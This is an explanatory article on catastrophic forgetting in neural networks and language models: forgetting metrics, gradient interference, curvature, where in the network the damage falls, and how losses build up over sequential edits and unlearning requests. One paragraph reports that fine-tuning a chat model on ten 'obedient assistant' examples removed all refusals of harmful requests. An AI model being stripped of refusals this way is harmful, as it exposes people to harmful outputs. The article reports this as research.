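# Catastrophic forgetting in sequential training, and how retained accuracy falls as update requests accumulate

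## What a network loses when it is trained in sequence, and how the loss is measured

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of a neural network's performance on earlier data when it trains on later data. Researchers modelling human memory first documented it in 1989. It matters now because people keep changing models after the main training to teach them new tasks, correct factual errors, or remove the influence of data that somebody wants deleted. An update request is a request for one such change. Sequential updating means handling these requests as they arrive, each time starting from the model that the previous update produced.

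A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers in it, called weights. A large language model has billions of them. The weights determine what output the network gives for an input such as a photograph or a question. The loss is a single number for how wrong those outputs are on some set of examples, and training means lowering it. To do that, the training program works out the gradient, which lists for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. It then moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

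$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L_B(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L_B$ for the loss on a small batch $B$ of examples, and $\eta$ for the step size. This is one gradient step, and training consists of thousands or millions of them.

The formula includes only the examples in $B$. If every batch is drawn at random from all the data, this does no harm, because each part of the data keeps reappearing and affecting the weights. If the data arrive in order, many consecutive batches contain only new material. The old and new answers depend on the same weights, so a step that improves the new answers can make the old ones worse, and the loss includes no penalty for this.

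Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, measured how much accuracy a network loses when it learns tasks in sequence. They used 20 tasks, each requiring the network to recognise handwritten digits rotated by a fixed angle, with 1,000 training examples per task. After one pass through the data, average test accuracy was 83% for a network trained on all the examples shuffled together and 53% for one trained on the tasks in sequence. The gap widened with more training. After five passes, accuracy rose to 89% with shuffled examples and fell to 43% with sequential tasks.

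### The first demonstrations

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports the results of the experiment that made the problem known. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a 1 until it answered all of them correctly. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that involve a 2. Correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within the first five trials on the twos, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth trial.

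Their second experiment copied a 1959 study in which people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. *One system for learning and remembering episodes and rules* (2024) recounts that the people kept most of the first list, while the network lost nearly all of it. The same network learned both lists when trained on them together, so it had enough capacity for both.

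Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in networks trained on items one after another and then tested on recognising them. The networks' ability to tell studied items from new ones also either fell or fluctuated as learning went on. Ratcliff tried several variants, including a network that had knowledge before the test began, but none solved either problem.

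How severe forgetting appears depends partly on how it is scored. The early studies counted a pattern as forgotten if the network's output missed the target by more than a fixed margin. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how long the network took to relearn the old material, and, by French's account, networks that had apparently lost everything could often relearn it very quickly. Although later work found cases where the loss went deeper, zero accuracy on old data is weak evidence that the information has gone from the weights. The old skill may still be recoverable, even when the aim was to delete it.

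French treats catastrophic forgetting as an extreme case of the tension between plasticity, the ability to learn from new data, and stability, the ability to keep what was learned from old data. Holding a network's weights in place preserves stability but limits plasticity, and letting them move freely does the reverse.

### What should stay the same

The retained set is the data on which an update should not change the model's performance. Its contents depend on the request.

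After a network trains on a new task, forgetting is measured on the data of all the earlier tasks, in practice with a held-out test set for each. Each new task adds one more test set to the next measurement.

What a network loses is much harder to determine after a correction, because everything else it knows should stay the same. Knowledge editing changes a few weights so that a language model gives a new answer to a factual question. In an example from *The Mirage of Model Editing* by Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), an edit makes the model answer "Horacio Coppola" when asked whom Grete Stern married, and a control question checks that its answer about when the clock tower in London was built has not changed. *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* (2025) states the strict requirement that after $n$ rounds of edits, all $n$ sets of new facts hold and no other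 knowledge changes. Researchers cannot test everything a model knows, so they test samples. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, check neighbouring facts (similar facts about other subjects), earlier edits, and ordinary language tasks such as judging whether a review is positive.

A deletion request specifies a forget set, the data whose influence must be removed from the model. Unlearning means trying to change the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the forget set. The retained set is the training data left after all deletions so far, so it shrinks with each request. Park, Shin and Woo (2026), in *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal*, also track the data from earlier deletion requests, because a later update can make the model recognise it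 again.

### The accuracy matrix

For a sequence of tasks, most of the standard measures come from one table. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato test the model on every task each time it finishes one, and write $R_{i,j}$ for the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$. Here is an invented case with three tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
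| After training on task 2 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| After training on task 3 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

The average of the bottom row, 0.73, is the final average accuracy. It mixes up how well the model learned with how much it kept. Backward transfer separates the two, by comparing the final accuracy on each earlier task with the accuracy just after the model learned it. With $T$ tasks in all:

$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,j} - R_{j,j}\right)$$

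In the example, this is the average of 0.60 − 0.80 and 0.70 − 0.90, which is −0.20. A negative value means forgetting, while a positive value means later training helped the earlier tasks, which can happen when tasks are related.

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, objected that this ignores what happens in between. In the table, training on task 2 improved task 1 from 0.80 to 0.84, and the model later lost that gain as well. Their average forgetting therefore starts from the best accuracy the model ever had on the task:

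$$F_T = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{l<T} R_{l,j} - R_{T,j}\right)$$

That gives the average of 0.24 and 0.20, or 0.22. The sign is reversed, so here a higher number is worse.

Papers do not use these names consistently. *FreeMOCA* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious software, also reports "backward transfer", but averages over every pair of an earlier and a later task, including the intermediate rows. Applied to the table above, its formula gives −0.12 for the same model. Backward transfer figures from two papers are comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

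A model that learns nothing new has zero average forgetting and zero backward transfer, however badly it does on the later tasks. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore pair forgetting with a second measure, intransigence, which is the accuracy of a reference model trained on all the data so far minus the accuracy of the sequentially updated model, both on the newest task. If the reference model scored 0.93 on task 3, intransigence in the example would be 0.05.

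### Accuracy on a retained set

Deletions and edits often come without a neat list of tasks, and the basic measure is then retained-set accuracy. After request $t$, with weights $\theta_t$ and retained set $D_r^{(t)}$, it is

$$A_t = \frac{1}{|D_r^{(t)}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_r^{(t)}} \mathbf{1}\left[f_{\theta_t}(x)=y\right]$$

Retained accuracy is the share of retained examples that the updated model $f_{\theta_t}$ gets right. Researchers often compute it on held-out examples of the same kind, because a network may have memorised its training examples.

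A steady average can hide a lot of movement. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that remembering one American president does not make up for forgetting another, so they count item by item. Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions and its accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. That could be 100 answers lost and none gained, or 150 lost and 50 gained. Some of these flips are luck, since a model that guesses will be right on one occasion and wrong on the next. Their correction assumes that the model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among $k$ options, and subtracts

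$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,\left(1-a_{\text{after}}\right)$$

where $a$ is overall accuracy. In the example that is 2 percentage points, so a raw loss of 15% becomes 13%. Harmon and colleagues add the same caution that the relearning experiments suggested decades earlier: a lost answer may be one that the model still holds but no longer produces when asked in that way.

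Accuracy also misses changes in a model's probabilities that don't change its answer. If the probability of the right answer drops from 0.90 to 0.55, the model still answers correctly. KL divergence detects the drop because it measures how far one model's predicted probabilities are from another's: $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$, which is zero only if the two agree exactly. Many methods add it to the loss to penalize moving away from the old model's outputs on retained data.

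### The first request and the hundredth

The usual test of how edits affect unrelated questions is called locality. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) defines it as the share of out-of-scope prompts on which the model's prediction is the same after edit $i$ as after edit $i-1$. Because each comparison goes back only one edit, the test can miss damage that builds up slowly. Suppose each edit leaves 99.9% of unrelated answers unchanged, which almost any test would score as perfect. If the losses are independent and never reverse, about 90% of the original answers remain after 100 edits and 37% after 1,000.

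Real losses need not follow that curve, which is another reason to distrust a test after one request. Each update starts from weights changed by all the earlier ones, and the hundredth can undo the previous 99, which a single-request test cannot detect. Yang and colleagues found only minor side effects from single edits, but average success of about 10% after 1,000 sequential edits. For ROME, a widely used editing method, Gupta and colleagues found a slow decline followed by an abrupt one, when a single edit disabled the model. For deletion, *FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports minimal harm from removing a forget set all at once, but a rapid decline within 25 successive requests. Long sequences do not always cause such losses. In *EngramEdit* (2026), a model kept over 96% of its average score on general tasks after 5,000 edits. A score after one request could not have distinguished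 that method from the ones that failed. Telling them apart requires measuring $A_t$ at many values of $t$ and comparing each result with a fixed starting point or, for deletions, with a model that never saw the deleted data.

### Why deletion has its own yardstick

The usual standard for unlearning is a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. An unlearned model should match its accuracy on both the forget set and the retained data. The original model is the wrong target because it learned from the forget set.

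The right accuracy on the deleted data is often far from zero. In *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), an image classifier retrained without a random 30% of its training images still classifies 91.9% of those images correctly, compared with 92.1% of ordinary test images, because it has learned from similar ones. A method that pushed this figure to zero would have damaged the model and possibly made the deleted images identifiable. If the request removes whole classes, the retrained model does score zero on them, as it did in the experiments of Park and colleagues. *UnAct* (2026) uses a single measure of distance from the retrained model, which penalises both lost accuracy on retained classes and too large a deviation on the forgotten ones.

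The accuracy an unlearning method should reach on retained data also changes as more data is deleted. In *FaLW* (2026), an image classifier retrained without a random 10% of its data scores 64.2% on test images, compared with 62.1% without 20% and 59.2% without 30%. That decline comes from having less data, so it should not be counted against an unlearning method. In Park and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of the retrained models rose from 76.6% to 77.2% over three rounds of class deletion, presumably because fewer classes are easier to tell apart. A method that stayed at 76.6% throughout would look stable compared with the original model, but would end 0.6 percentage points below the retrained one.

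Retraining a large language model for every request is infeasible, so researchers use a substitute that takes less compute. Xu and colleagues follow the approach of *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark built on fictitious authors. They train one copy of a model further on invented data, including both the part to be forgotten and the part to be retained. They train a second copy on the retained part only and use it in place of the retrained model. This works because the invented facts were new to both copies. The method tests the deletion of something learned recently and in one place, which may well be easier than deleting something scattered through the original training data.

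The standard also reveals a problem with adapters, which are small sets of added weights that developers train while the original weights stay fixed. LoRA is the common kind. Adapters are an attractive way to learn a new task while protecting old skills, since removing the adapter restores the old model exactly. This is a weakness for deletion because, as Xu and colleagues point out, the forget-set information can remain in the original weights, and someone may be able to reactivate it.

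## How one gradient update changes what was learned before

A gradient step on new data also changes the loss on old data, and for a small step the size of that change is easy to work out. Let $g_{\text{new}}$ be the gradient of the loss on the new batch and $g_{\text{old}}$ the gradient of the loss on the old data, both at the current weights $\theta$. The step moves the weights by $-\eta\, g_{\text{new}}$. Over a short distance a smooth function changes by roughly its slope times the distance, which gives

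$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta-\eta\, g_{\text{new}})-L_{\text{old}}(\theta)\;\approx\;-\eta\; g_{\text{old}}^\top g_{\text{new}}$$

The inner product $g_{\text{old}}^\top g_{\text{new}}$ multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, the gradients point in broadly the same direction, and the step lowers both losses. If it is zero, the old loss changes only by an amount that shrinks with the square of the step size. If it is negative, the step lowers the new loss but raises the old one, which is called interference. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) proposes training networks to make these products large, so that examples share weights where their gradients align and use separate weights where they conflict.

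In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the sign and size of the product predict which answers a language model loses. They gave benchmark questions to five models with 1 to 7 billion weights, trained each model on the questions it got wrong, and retested it on the ones it had got right. Of the retested questions with a negative product, they compared the most negative third with the third closest to zero. On a general-knowledge exam, a 3-billion-weight Qwen model lost 118 questions (38%) from the first group and none from the second. Most other combinations of model and exam gave similar results, but on medical questions one model lost 12.6% of the first group and 11.1% of the second.

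The product is a sum over weights, so the same step lowers the old loss through some weights and raises it through others. In the smallest Qwen model on the general-knowledge exam, 48% of the weights contributed +692 to the sum and the other 52% contributed −1,851. The total was −1,159, so the old loss rose.

### A worked example with two inputs

A linear model with two weights is small enough to work through by hand. For an input $x=(x_1,x_2)$, it predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Suppose training on old data has left it with weights $(1,0)$, so that for the old input $(1,0)$ it predicts exactly 1, the target.

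Now a new example arrives, with input $(0.6,0.8)$ and target 0. The model predicts 0.6, so it is off by 0.6. Many different weights would fit the new example. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, use the fact that gradient descent on such a model, run to convergence, ends at the fitting weights closest to where it started. For a single example with input $x$ and target $y$, that smallest change is

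$$\Delta w=\frac{y-w^\top x}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\,x$$

The new input has length 1, so the update changes the weights by $-0.6\times(0.6,0.8)=(-0.36,-0.48)$, to $(0.64,-0.48)$. The prediction for the new input is now $0.64\times0.6-0.48\times0.8=0$, as required, but the prediction for the old input has fallen from 1 to 0.64.

The weights $(1,-0.75)$ fit both examples exactly, but training on the new one alone missed that solution.

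If the new input is instead $(0,1)$, at right angles to the old one, and its target is −0.6, the model predicts 0 and is again off by 0.6. The smallest change that corrects this is $(0,-0.6)$, which makes the weights $(1,-0.6)$ and leaves the old prediction at exactly 1. Both updates moved the weights by a distance of 0.6. Parameter drift, the distance between the current weights and those before the first update, is therefore a poor guide to damage unless we also know its direction.

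### When the old loss is already at its minimum

For the overlapping input, the old squared-error loss, $\tfrac12(\text{prediction}-\text{target})^2$, rose from 0 to $\tfrac12\times0.36^2=0.0648$, but the first-order formula predicts no increase. The gradient of this loss for an example is its error times its input. The old error was zero, so $g_{\text{old}}$ was zero, and the formula therefore predicts no damage from any new example.

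What is missing is curvature, meaning how quickly the slope itself changes as the weights move. For any weight change $\Delta\theta$,

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}}\;\approx\; g_{\text{old}}^\top\Delta\theta+\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top H_{\text{old}}\,\Delta\theta$$

where the Hessian $H_{\text{old}}$ is the table of second derivatives of the old loss. In the example it has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so the second term is $\tfrac12\times(-0.36)^2$, which accounts for the whole 0.0648. As *PLATE* (2026) points out, the gradient of a well-trained model's old loss is close to zero, so for small updates this quadratic term dominates. At a minimum the term cannot be negative. A small update there can harm the old data or leave it alone, but it can't help.

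In *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020) used this to show that the damage is at most $\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. In the two-input example the bound is 0.18, nearly three times the actual damage, because most of the weight change was in a direction where the old loss is flat. They then trained networks on two digit-recognition tasks, with or without settings that favour flat minima (such as randomly switching off units during training). The forgetting score was 1.6 with those settings on both tasks and 19.4 with them on neither. Using them on the first task alone gave 4.8, and on the second alone 12.5, so the flatness of the old minimum mattered more. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) notes that the bound is not very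 informative once the weights have moved far, but still found that curvature and forgetting rose together across networks of different sizes.

Gradient products can predict forgetting even when old gradients start near zero, as the two-input example shows. Suppose training takes many tiny steps instead of one large step. The first step leaves the old loss unchanged to first order, but it pushes the old prediction slightly below 1. The old gradient is then no longer zero and opposes the new one, so every later step increases the old loss to first order. These increases add up to the same 0.0648.

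Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, measured the slope and curvature terms in small language models that learned to classify sentiment and then news topics. In a sample of single updates to two of the models, they could reliably break down 19 large increases in the old loss. The slope accounted for most of the increase in 17 of them, and curvature added substantially to the other two. In a separate experiment, the slope predicted that one update would lower the old loss by 0.13, but the loss rose by 0.29.

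Their measurements also show that the simple formula does not match how models are usually trained. Most language models train with Adam, an optimiser that moves the weights along a running average of recent gradients, rescaled for each weight. The change in the old loss therefore depends on that whole movement, not only on the current gradient. In all 13 training runs that Ruscio and colleagues replayed step by step, the gradients stored from earlier steps on balance pushed probability away from the old answers, while the current gradient pushed it back. Checking only $g_{\text{old}}^\top g_{\text{new}}$ would have given the wrong direction for the change in the old loss on many steps.

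In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) made small changes to the weights of models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They measured the effect on each fact's margin, the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the best wrong one. A linear approximation predicted these effects almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998, but all five of the preregistered predictions of forgetting that they based on it failed on new data. In the smallest model, losing a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any on which they had checked the approximation. When a fact's sensitivity to weight changes shifted too little to use up its margin, the model never forgot the fact, in 44,976 combinations of a fact and a training run. About two thirds of the facts did not meet this condition, but the models retained most of those too.

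### Overlap between old and new inputs

Predictions are often easier to follow than losses. In the worked example the old loss had zero slope, but the old prediction began to fall with the first step. What determines its fall is how far the two predictions depend on the same weights:

$$K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)^\top\,\nabla_\theta f(x')$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's prediction for input $x$. The function $K$ is the neural tangent kernel, and it is large when a weight change that raises one prediction also raises the other. For a linear model it is just the inner product of the two inputs, which was 0.6 for the overlapping pair and 0 for the pair at right angles. With squared error, a gradient step on one new example changes an old prediction by

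$$\Delta f(x_{\text{old}})\approx-\eta\,K(x_{\text{old}},x_{\text{new}})\,\bigl(f(x_{\text{new}})-y_{\text{new}}\bigr)$$

*A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (2020) defines forgetting as this drift in old predictions. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, give the drift after training on the new data to the end. If $K_{on}$ holds the kernel values between old and new inputs, $K_{nn}$ those among the new inputs, and $r$ the initial errors on the new data, then

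$$\Delta f_{\text{old}}=-K_{on}\,K_{nn}^{-1}\,r$$

For the two inputs above, this is $-0.6\times1\times0.6=-0.36$, exactly the drop from 1 to 0.64. Every term on the right-hand side is known before training on the new data begins. The formula is exact if only the last, linear layer trains. Otherwise, it is an approximation that assumes the kernel stays roughly constant. In small image classifiers, the predicted and actual drift pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. Hidekel and Raviv also found that old predictions tend to move together. On two image benchmarks, one to six patterns of change across the old outputs made up 50–90% of the drift.

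Overlap is necessary for damage in this picture, but it isn't sufficient. If the new examples are the same as the old ones, overlap is complete and further training does no harm. For partial overlap in the linear model, if some weights $w^*$ fit both examples, the inputs have length 1, and the angle between them is $\varphi$, the old prediction moves by $\lVert w^*-w\rVert\,\sin\varphi\,\cos\varphi$, which is $0.75\times0.8\times0.6=0.36$ in the worked example. The damage is zero at 0° and 90° and greatest at 45°. Evron and colleagues prove the same pattern for one pass through two larger linear tasks, although nearly aligned tasks do worst if training keeps alternating between them.

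*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) trained an image classifier to tell two objects apart, such as ships and trucks, and then trained it on a second pair. Training on a pair of animals caused more forgetting than training on another pair of objects. When the first task mixed two animals with two objects, the pattern reversed, and later training on objects mainly reduced accuracy on the original objects. The paper's explanation is that the mixed task forced the network to form representations of animals and objects that barely overlapped, while training only on objects did not. This suggests that similarity between tasks has to be judged by the network's internal features, which depend on what it has already learned.

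### Where in the network the damage falls

Ramasesh and colleagues also asked which layers caused the forgetting. They split ten classes of small photographs into two tasks of five and trained three types of image network on one task after the other. The layers near the input barely changed during the second task, and freezing the lowest ones reduced accuracy on it only slightly. Resetting the layers nearest the output to their earlier values restored much of the lost accuracy on the first task. For several years, the natural interpretation was that forgetting happens in the deep layers, close to the output.

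However, *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) traced forgetting in these models to the bottom layers, including the input embeddings that turn each token (a word or piece of a word) into numbers. Freezing those layers raised accuracy after sequential training from 11% to 44%, while the other methods tested reached at most 22%.

How far a layer moves does not show how much forgetting it causes, because large movements may be the ones that store the new knowledge. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, therefore trained language models on Korean text with one group of weights frozen at a time. They measured how much each freeze reduced forgetting, which they tracked as the rise in loss on English and code. The groups were the input embeddings, the output embeddings and everything in between (the body), each subdivided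 by the typical size of the gradients. An output embedding is the row of weights a model uses to score one token as a candidate for the next token.

In five settings with models of up to 1.4 billion weights, freezing the output embeddings with the smallest gradients removed 31–51% of the forgetting, and the models learned Korean just as well. Freezing the corresponding small-gradient weights elsewhere removed almost none of it. Freezing an equal number of weights in the body removed 0.4–12%, so the number of frozen weights does not explain the benefit of freezing the embeddings. The weights that mattered most for learning Korean were in the body.

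The affected rows belong to tokens that are rare in the new text. At each position, training raises the score of the token that comes next and slightly lowers the scores of all the others. A token that never comes next gets only downward pushes, which are tiny but nearly all point the same way. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by the typical size of that weight's gradients, so a small, consistent gradient produces as large a step as a large gradient does. This fits the inner-product formula, because old text that contains the token would push the same row upwards in similar contexts.

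Adam's formula includes a small constant, $\epsilon$, that limits this rescaling. Han and colleagues raised it from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-4}$ for the output embeddings only, which slows updates to the rows with the smallest gradients. They tested this change in eight settings, with models of 160 million to 12 billion weights from four families. In the seven settings where training was stable, it removed 39–68% of the forgetting without using any old data and generally without impairing learning. In the eighth, the smallest model collapsed at the learning rate that was best for the new data, even with the change.

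The result depends heavily on the new data. In a model with 410 million weights, the loss on old text rose by 0.04 after training on mathematics, 0.08 after code and 0.66 after Korean. The share of old text whose tokens were rare in the new data was 34%, 56% and 63% respectively. With English instruction data, which contains few unfamiliar tokens, most of the forgetting occurred in the body, and the same fix removed only 6–15% of the forgetting. Even on Korean, two of six runs with that model recovered little and learned less. The mechanism also requires an optimiser that rescales each weight separately, as Adam does. In most settings, a third to three fifths of the forgetting remained, some of it perhaps in the attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text. Freezing those layers removed 43% of the forgetting in one test on Korean instructions, but Han and colleagues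 do not explain this share.

Freezing the bottom layers worked for Zheng and colleagues, but it made both forgetting and learning worse on Korean. These results need not conflict, because Zheng and colleagues changed the questions while keeping the language and the form of the answers, so there was little new vocabulary to change the output embeddings. Forgetting does not seem to occur in the same layer in every network.

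### Erased, or only out of reach?

The fast relearning in early experiments suggested that lost answers can remain in the weights, but those networks were tiny. Zheng and colleagues ran a stricter test on language models. They trained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, then taught it to answer questions about them. When they next trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

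Zheng and colleagues then retrained copies of the model briefly on questions about half of the original people and tested them on the other half. One invented person's birthday gives no clue to another's, so a correct answer had to come from information still in the weights. Accuracy recovered to nearly 100% for copies taken during the first 150 steps of training on the new people, and to 96% for those taken at the end. They call this spurious forgetting because, on their account, the model still had the knowledge but had stopped applying it to that kind of question.

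Their other well-known result is weaker evidence. Training a chat model on ten examples that recast it as an obedient assistant cut its refusal of harmful requests from 100% to zero, and training it on ten examples of refusals restored the rate to about 99%. But refusing is one general behaviour, which a model could perhaps learn afresh from ten examples. The same reservation applies to one finding in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*. Sun, Yang and colleagues restored old performance by supplying part of a correct line of reasoning, which gives the model information as well as a cue. They also restored it by adding a meaningless string of text to the question, which is harder to explain unless the ability was still there.

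The language models in Ruscio and colleagues' experiments lost answers in a related way. The probability of the old answers fell in all 18 runs, but the models got better at choosing between those answers in 16. Three models stopped producing the old sentiment labels altogether, yet ranked the correct label above the other in 63%, 78% and 81% of cases. Guessing would give about 50%, so 63% is modest, but these models' scores of zero clearly exaggerated the loss.

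Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how a model can stop recalling knowledge so quickly and then recall it again. They trained a model on invented facts and then on new ones whose answers came from a different part of the vocabulary. Recall of the old facts collapsed, partly recovered while training continued on the new facts alone, and then slowly declined.

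Questions of the same form produce similar internal states in the model. Early in training, the errors on the new facts all push towards the new group of answers, so the internal states for old and new facts shift together. New answers then outrank the old ones, though the old answers keep their order among themselves. The network also rescales each internal state to a fixed length, so a large common shift shrinks the part that distinguishes one fact from another. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, this shrinking hurts them too, and training reverses the shift. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact build up and cause the slow decline in retained accuracy.

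To test this, Palit and colleagues subtracted the average shift from the model's scores for the old facts. This eliminated the collapse and left only the slow decline. They then trained OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on ordinary text, on new facts. Removing the single largest direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size changed nothing. Without that edit, the old facts recovered when the new ones were arbitrary, such as invented people with random employers, but never after training on real products and their manufacturers, where the type of product is a clue to the manufacturer and the common shift stays useful. The experiment used only one pretrained model, and the two kinds of new facts also differed in other ways.

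There is also evidence of real erasure. The slow decline in these experiments persisted after the common shift was removed, and the 4% that Zheng and colleagues could not recover may reflect the same erasure. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) argues that a small model trained on a very large dataset may reach a capacity limit, where it cannot absorb new information without overwriting some of the old. The invented biographies probably came nowhere near that limit.

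Han and colleagues reversed less than 5% of the forgetting by editing the output embeddings after training. They removed the shared part of the drift in the embedding rows, but found that the rest of the change in those rows had been compensating for it. The old knowledge could therefore still be present, even though this edit restored little of it.

When a language model is trained on new data, most of the sudden early loss of facts seems to occur because the model can no longer retrieve facts it still stores. The slow decline seems to be erasure of the facts themselves, and it continues for as long as the training does.

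## How the damage adds up over many updates

The same small loss per update can add up in different ways over a long sequence. Suppose each of $n$ updates moves the weights by a distance $\delta$. If all the moves point in the same direction, the parameter drift is $n\delta$. If their directions are unrelated, any two moves are nearly at right angles in a model with many weights. Their squared lengths then add up, as in Pythagoras' theorem, so the drift is about $\delta\sqrt n$.

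Near a minimum of the old loss, the damage grows with the square of the drift. If the curvature is $h$ in every direction, the old loss rises by about

$$\tfrac12\,h\,n\,\delta^2\ \text{ (unrelated directions)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \tfrac12\,h\,n^2\delta^2\ \text{ (same direction)}$$

With $\delta=0.1$ and $h=2$, the first update raises the old loss by 0.01. After 100 updates, the total increase is 1 if the update directions are unrelated and 100 if they are the same. The hundredth update alone adds about 0.01 in the first case and 1.99 in the second.

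The damage can also level off. Some training on old data before each update, for example, might pull the weights a tenth of the way back to where they started. If the update directions are unrelated, the squared drift then settles at $\delta^2/(1-0.9^2)\approx0.053$, and the old loss stays about 0.05 above its minimum however many updates follow.

These are rough estimates, since the curvature of a real network differs enormously between directions and the formula holds only near the minimum.

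### Why accuracy can fall suddenly

Accuracy may not track the loss. A correct answer becomes wrong only when drift reduces its margin, the right answer's lead over the best wrong one, to zero. Suppose every update cuts every margin by 0.05. If the margins are spread evenly from 0 to 5, each update makes another 1% of the initially correct answers wrong, so accuracy falls in a straight line. If they are spread evenly from 4 to 5, accuracy holds for 80 updates and then falls to zero over the next 20.

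An update of ordinary size can therefore set off a collapse, but only if many margins are similar in size and shrink together. This could happen through the common shift that Palit and colleagues found, which pushed all the old answers below the new ones at once. If some margins grow while others shrink, the losses are more spread out.

Perfect retained-set accuracy over many updates is weak evidence that the next update is safe, because accuracy doesn't fall until the margin on some example reaches zero. The average margin, or the KL divergence from the old model, would show the decline from the first update. This threshold effect explains a fall over several updates more easily than a fall at one. When a single edit disabled the model in Gupta and colleagues' tests of ROME, either earlier edits had already used up most of the margins or that edit was unusually damaging, and we can't tell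 which from an accuracy curve.

### Learning a task as a projection

For linear regression there is an exact theory, which Evron and colleagues set out in 2022. It assumes that each task has too few independent examples to determine all the weights, and that at least one set of weights, $w^*$, fits every task. As in the two-input example, training to convergence makes the smallest change that fits the current task, which gives

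$$w_t-w^*=P_t\,(w_{t-1}-w^*),\qquad P_t=I-X_t^{+}X_t$$

Here the rows of $X_t$ are the inputs of the task at step $t$, and $X_t^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $X_t$. The vector $w_{t-1}-w^*$ is the error in the weights before the update. Multiplying by $P_t$ removes the part of the error that affects predictions on the current task and leaves the rest unchanged. Geometrically, the update projects the weights onto the task's solution space, the set of all weights that fit the task.

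A projection never lengthens a vector, so the weights never get further from $w^*$. Pythagoras' theorem gives the exact change, which Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, use to compare task orders:

$$\lVert w_t-w^*\rVert^2=\lVert w_{t-1}-w^*\rVert^2-\lVert w_t-w_{t-1}\rVert^2$$

Each update reduces the squared distance to $w^*$ by at least the square of its own length, so the squared lengths of all the updates add up to at most the squared distance at the start. If the weights start at distance 1, at most 100 updates can have length 0.1. The constant-speed drift in the estimates above therefore cannot continue forever here.

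Forgetting is still possible, because an update can turn the remaining error towards directions that matter to earlier tasks. Evron and colleagues define forgetting after $k$ updates as the average loss over the tasks so far:

$$F(k)=\frac1k\sum_{t=1}^{k}\lVert X_t w_k-y_t\rVert^2$$

where $y_t$ holds the targets. Every task has zero loss immediately after the model trains on it, so this is also the average increase in loss since then. With the data and $w^*$ scaled to length at most 1, forgetting lies between 0 and 1.

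In the two-input example, fitting the new input $(0.6,0.8)$ left the prediction for the old input $(1,0)$ 0.36 too low. Refitting the old input moves the weights to $(1,-0.48)$, and refitting the new one moves them to $(0.8704,-0.6528)$, where the old prediction is only 0.13 too low. Repeating this pair of refits twice more reduces the error to 0.047 and then 0.017. Each refit multiplies the weights' distance from the joint solution, $(1,-0.75)$, by 0.6, the cosine of the angle between the inputs. Each pair of refits therefore multiplies the error by 0.36.

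For two tasks in alternation, Evron and colleagues prove that forgetting after $k$ updates is at most

$$\tfrac12\max_\theta\,(\cos^2\theta)^{k-1}(1-\cos^2\theta)$$

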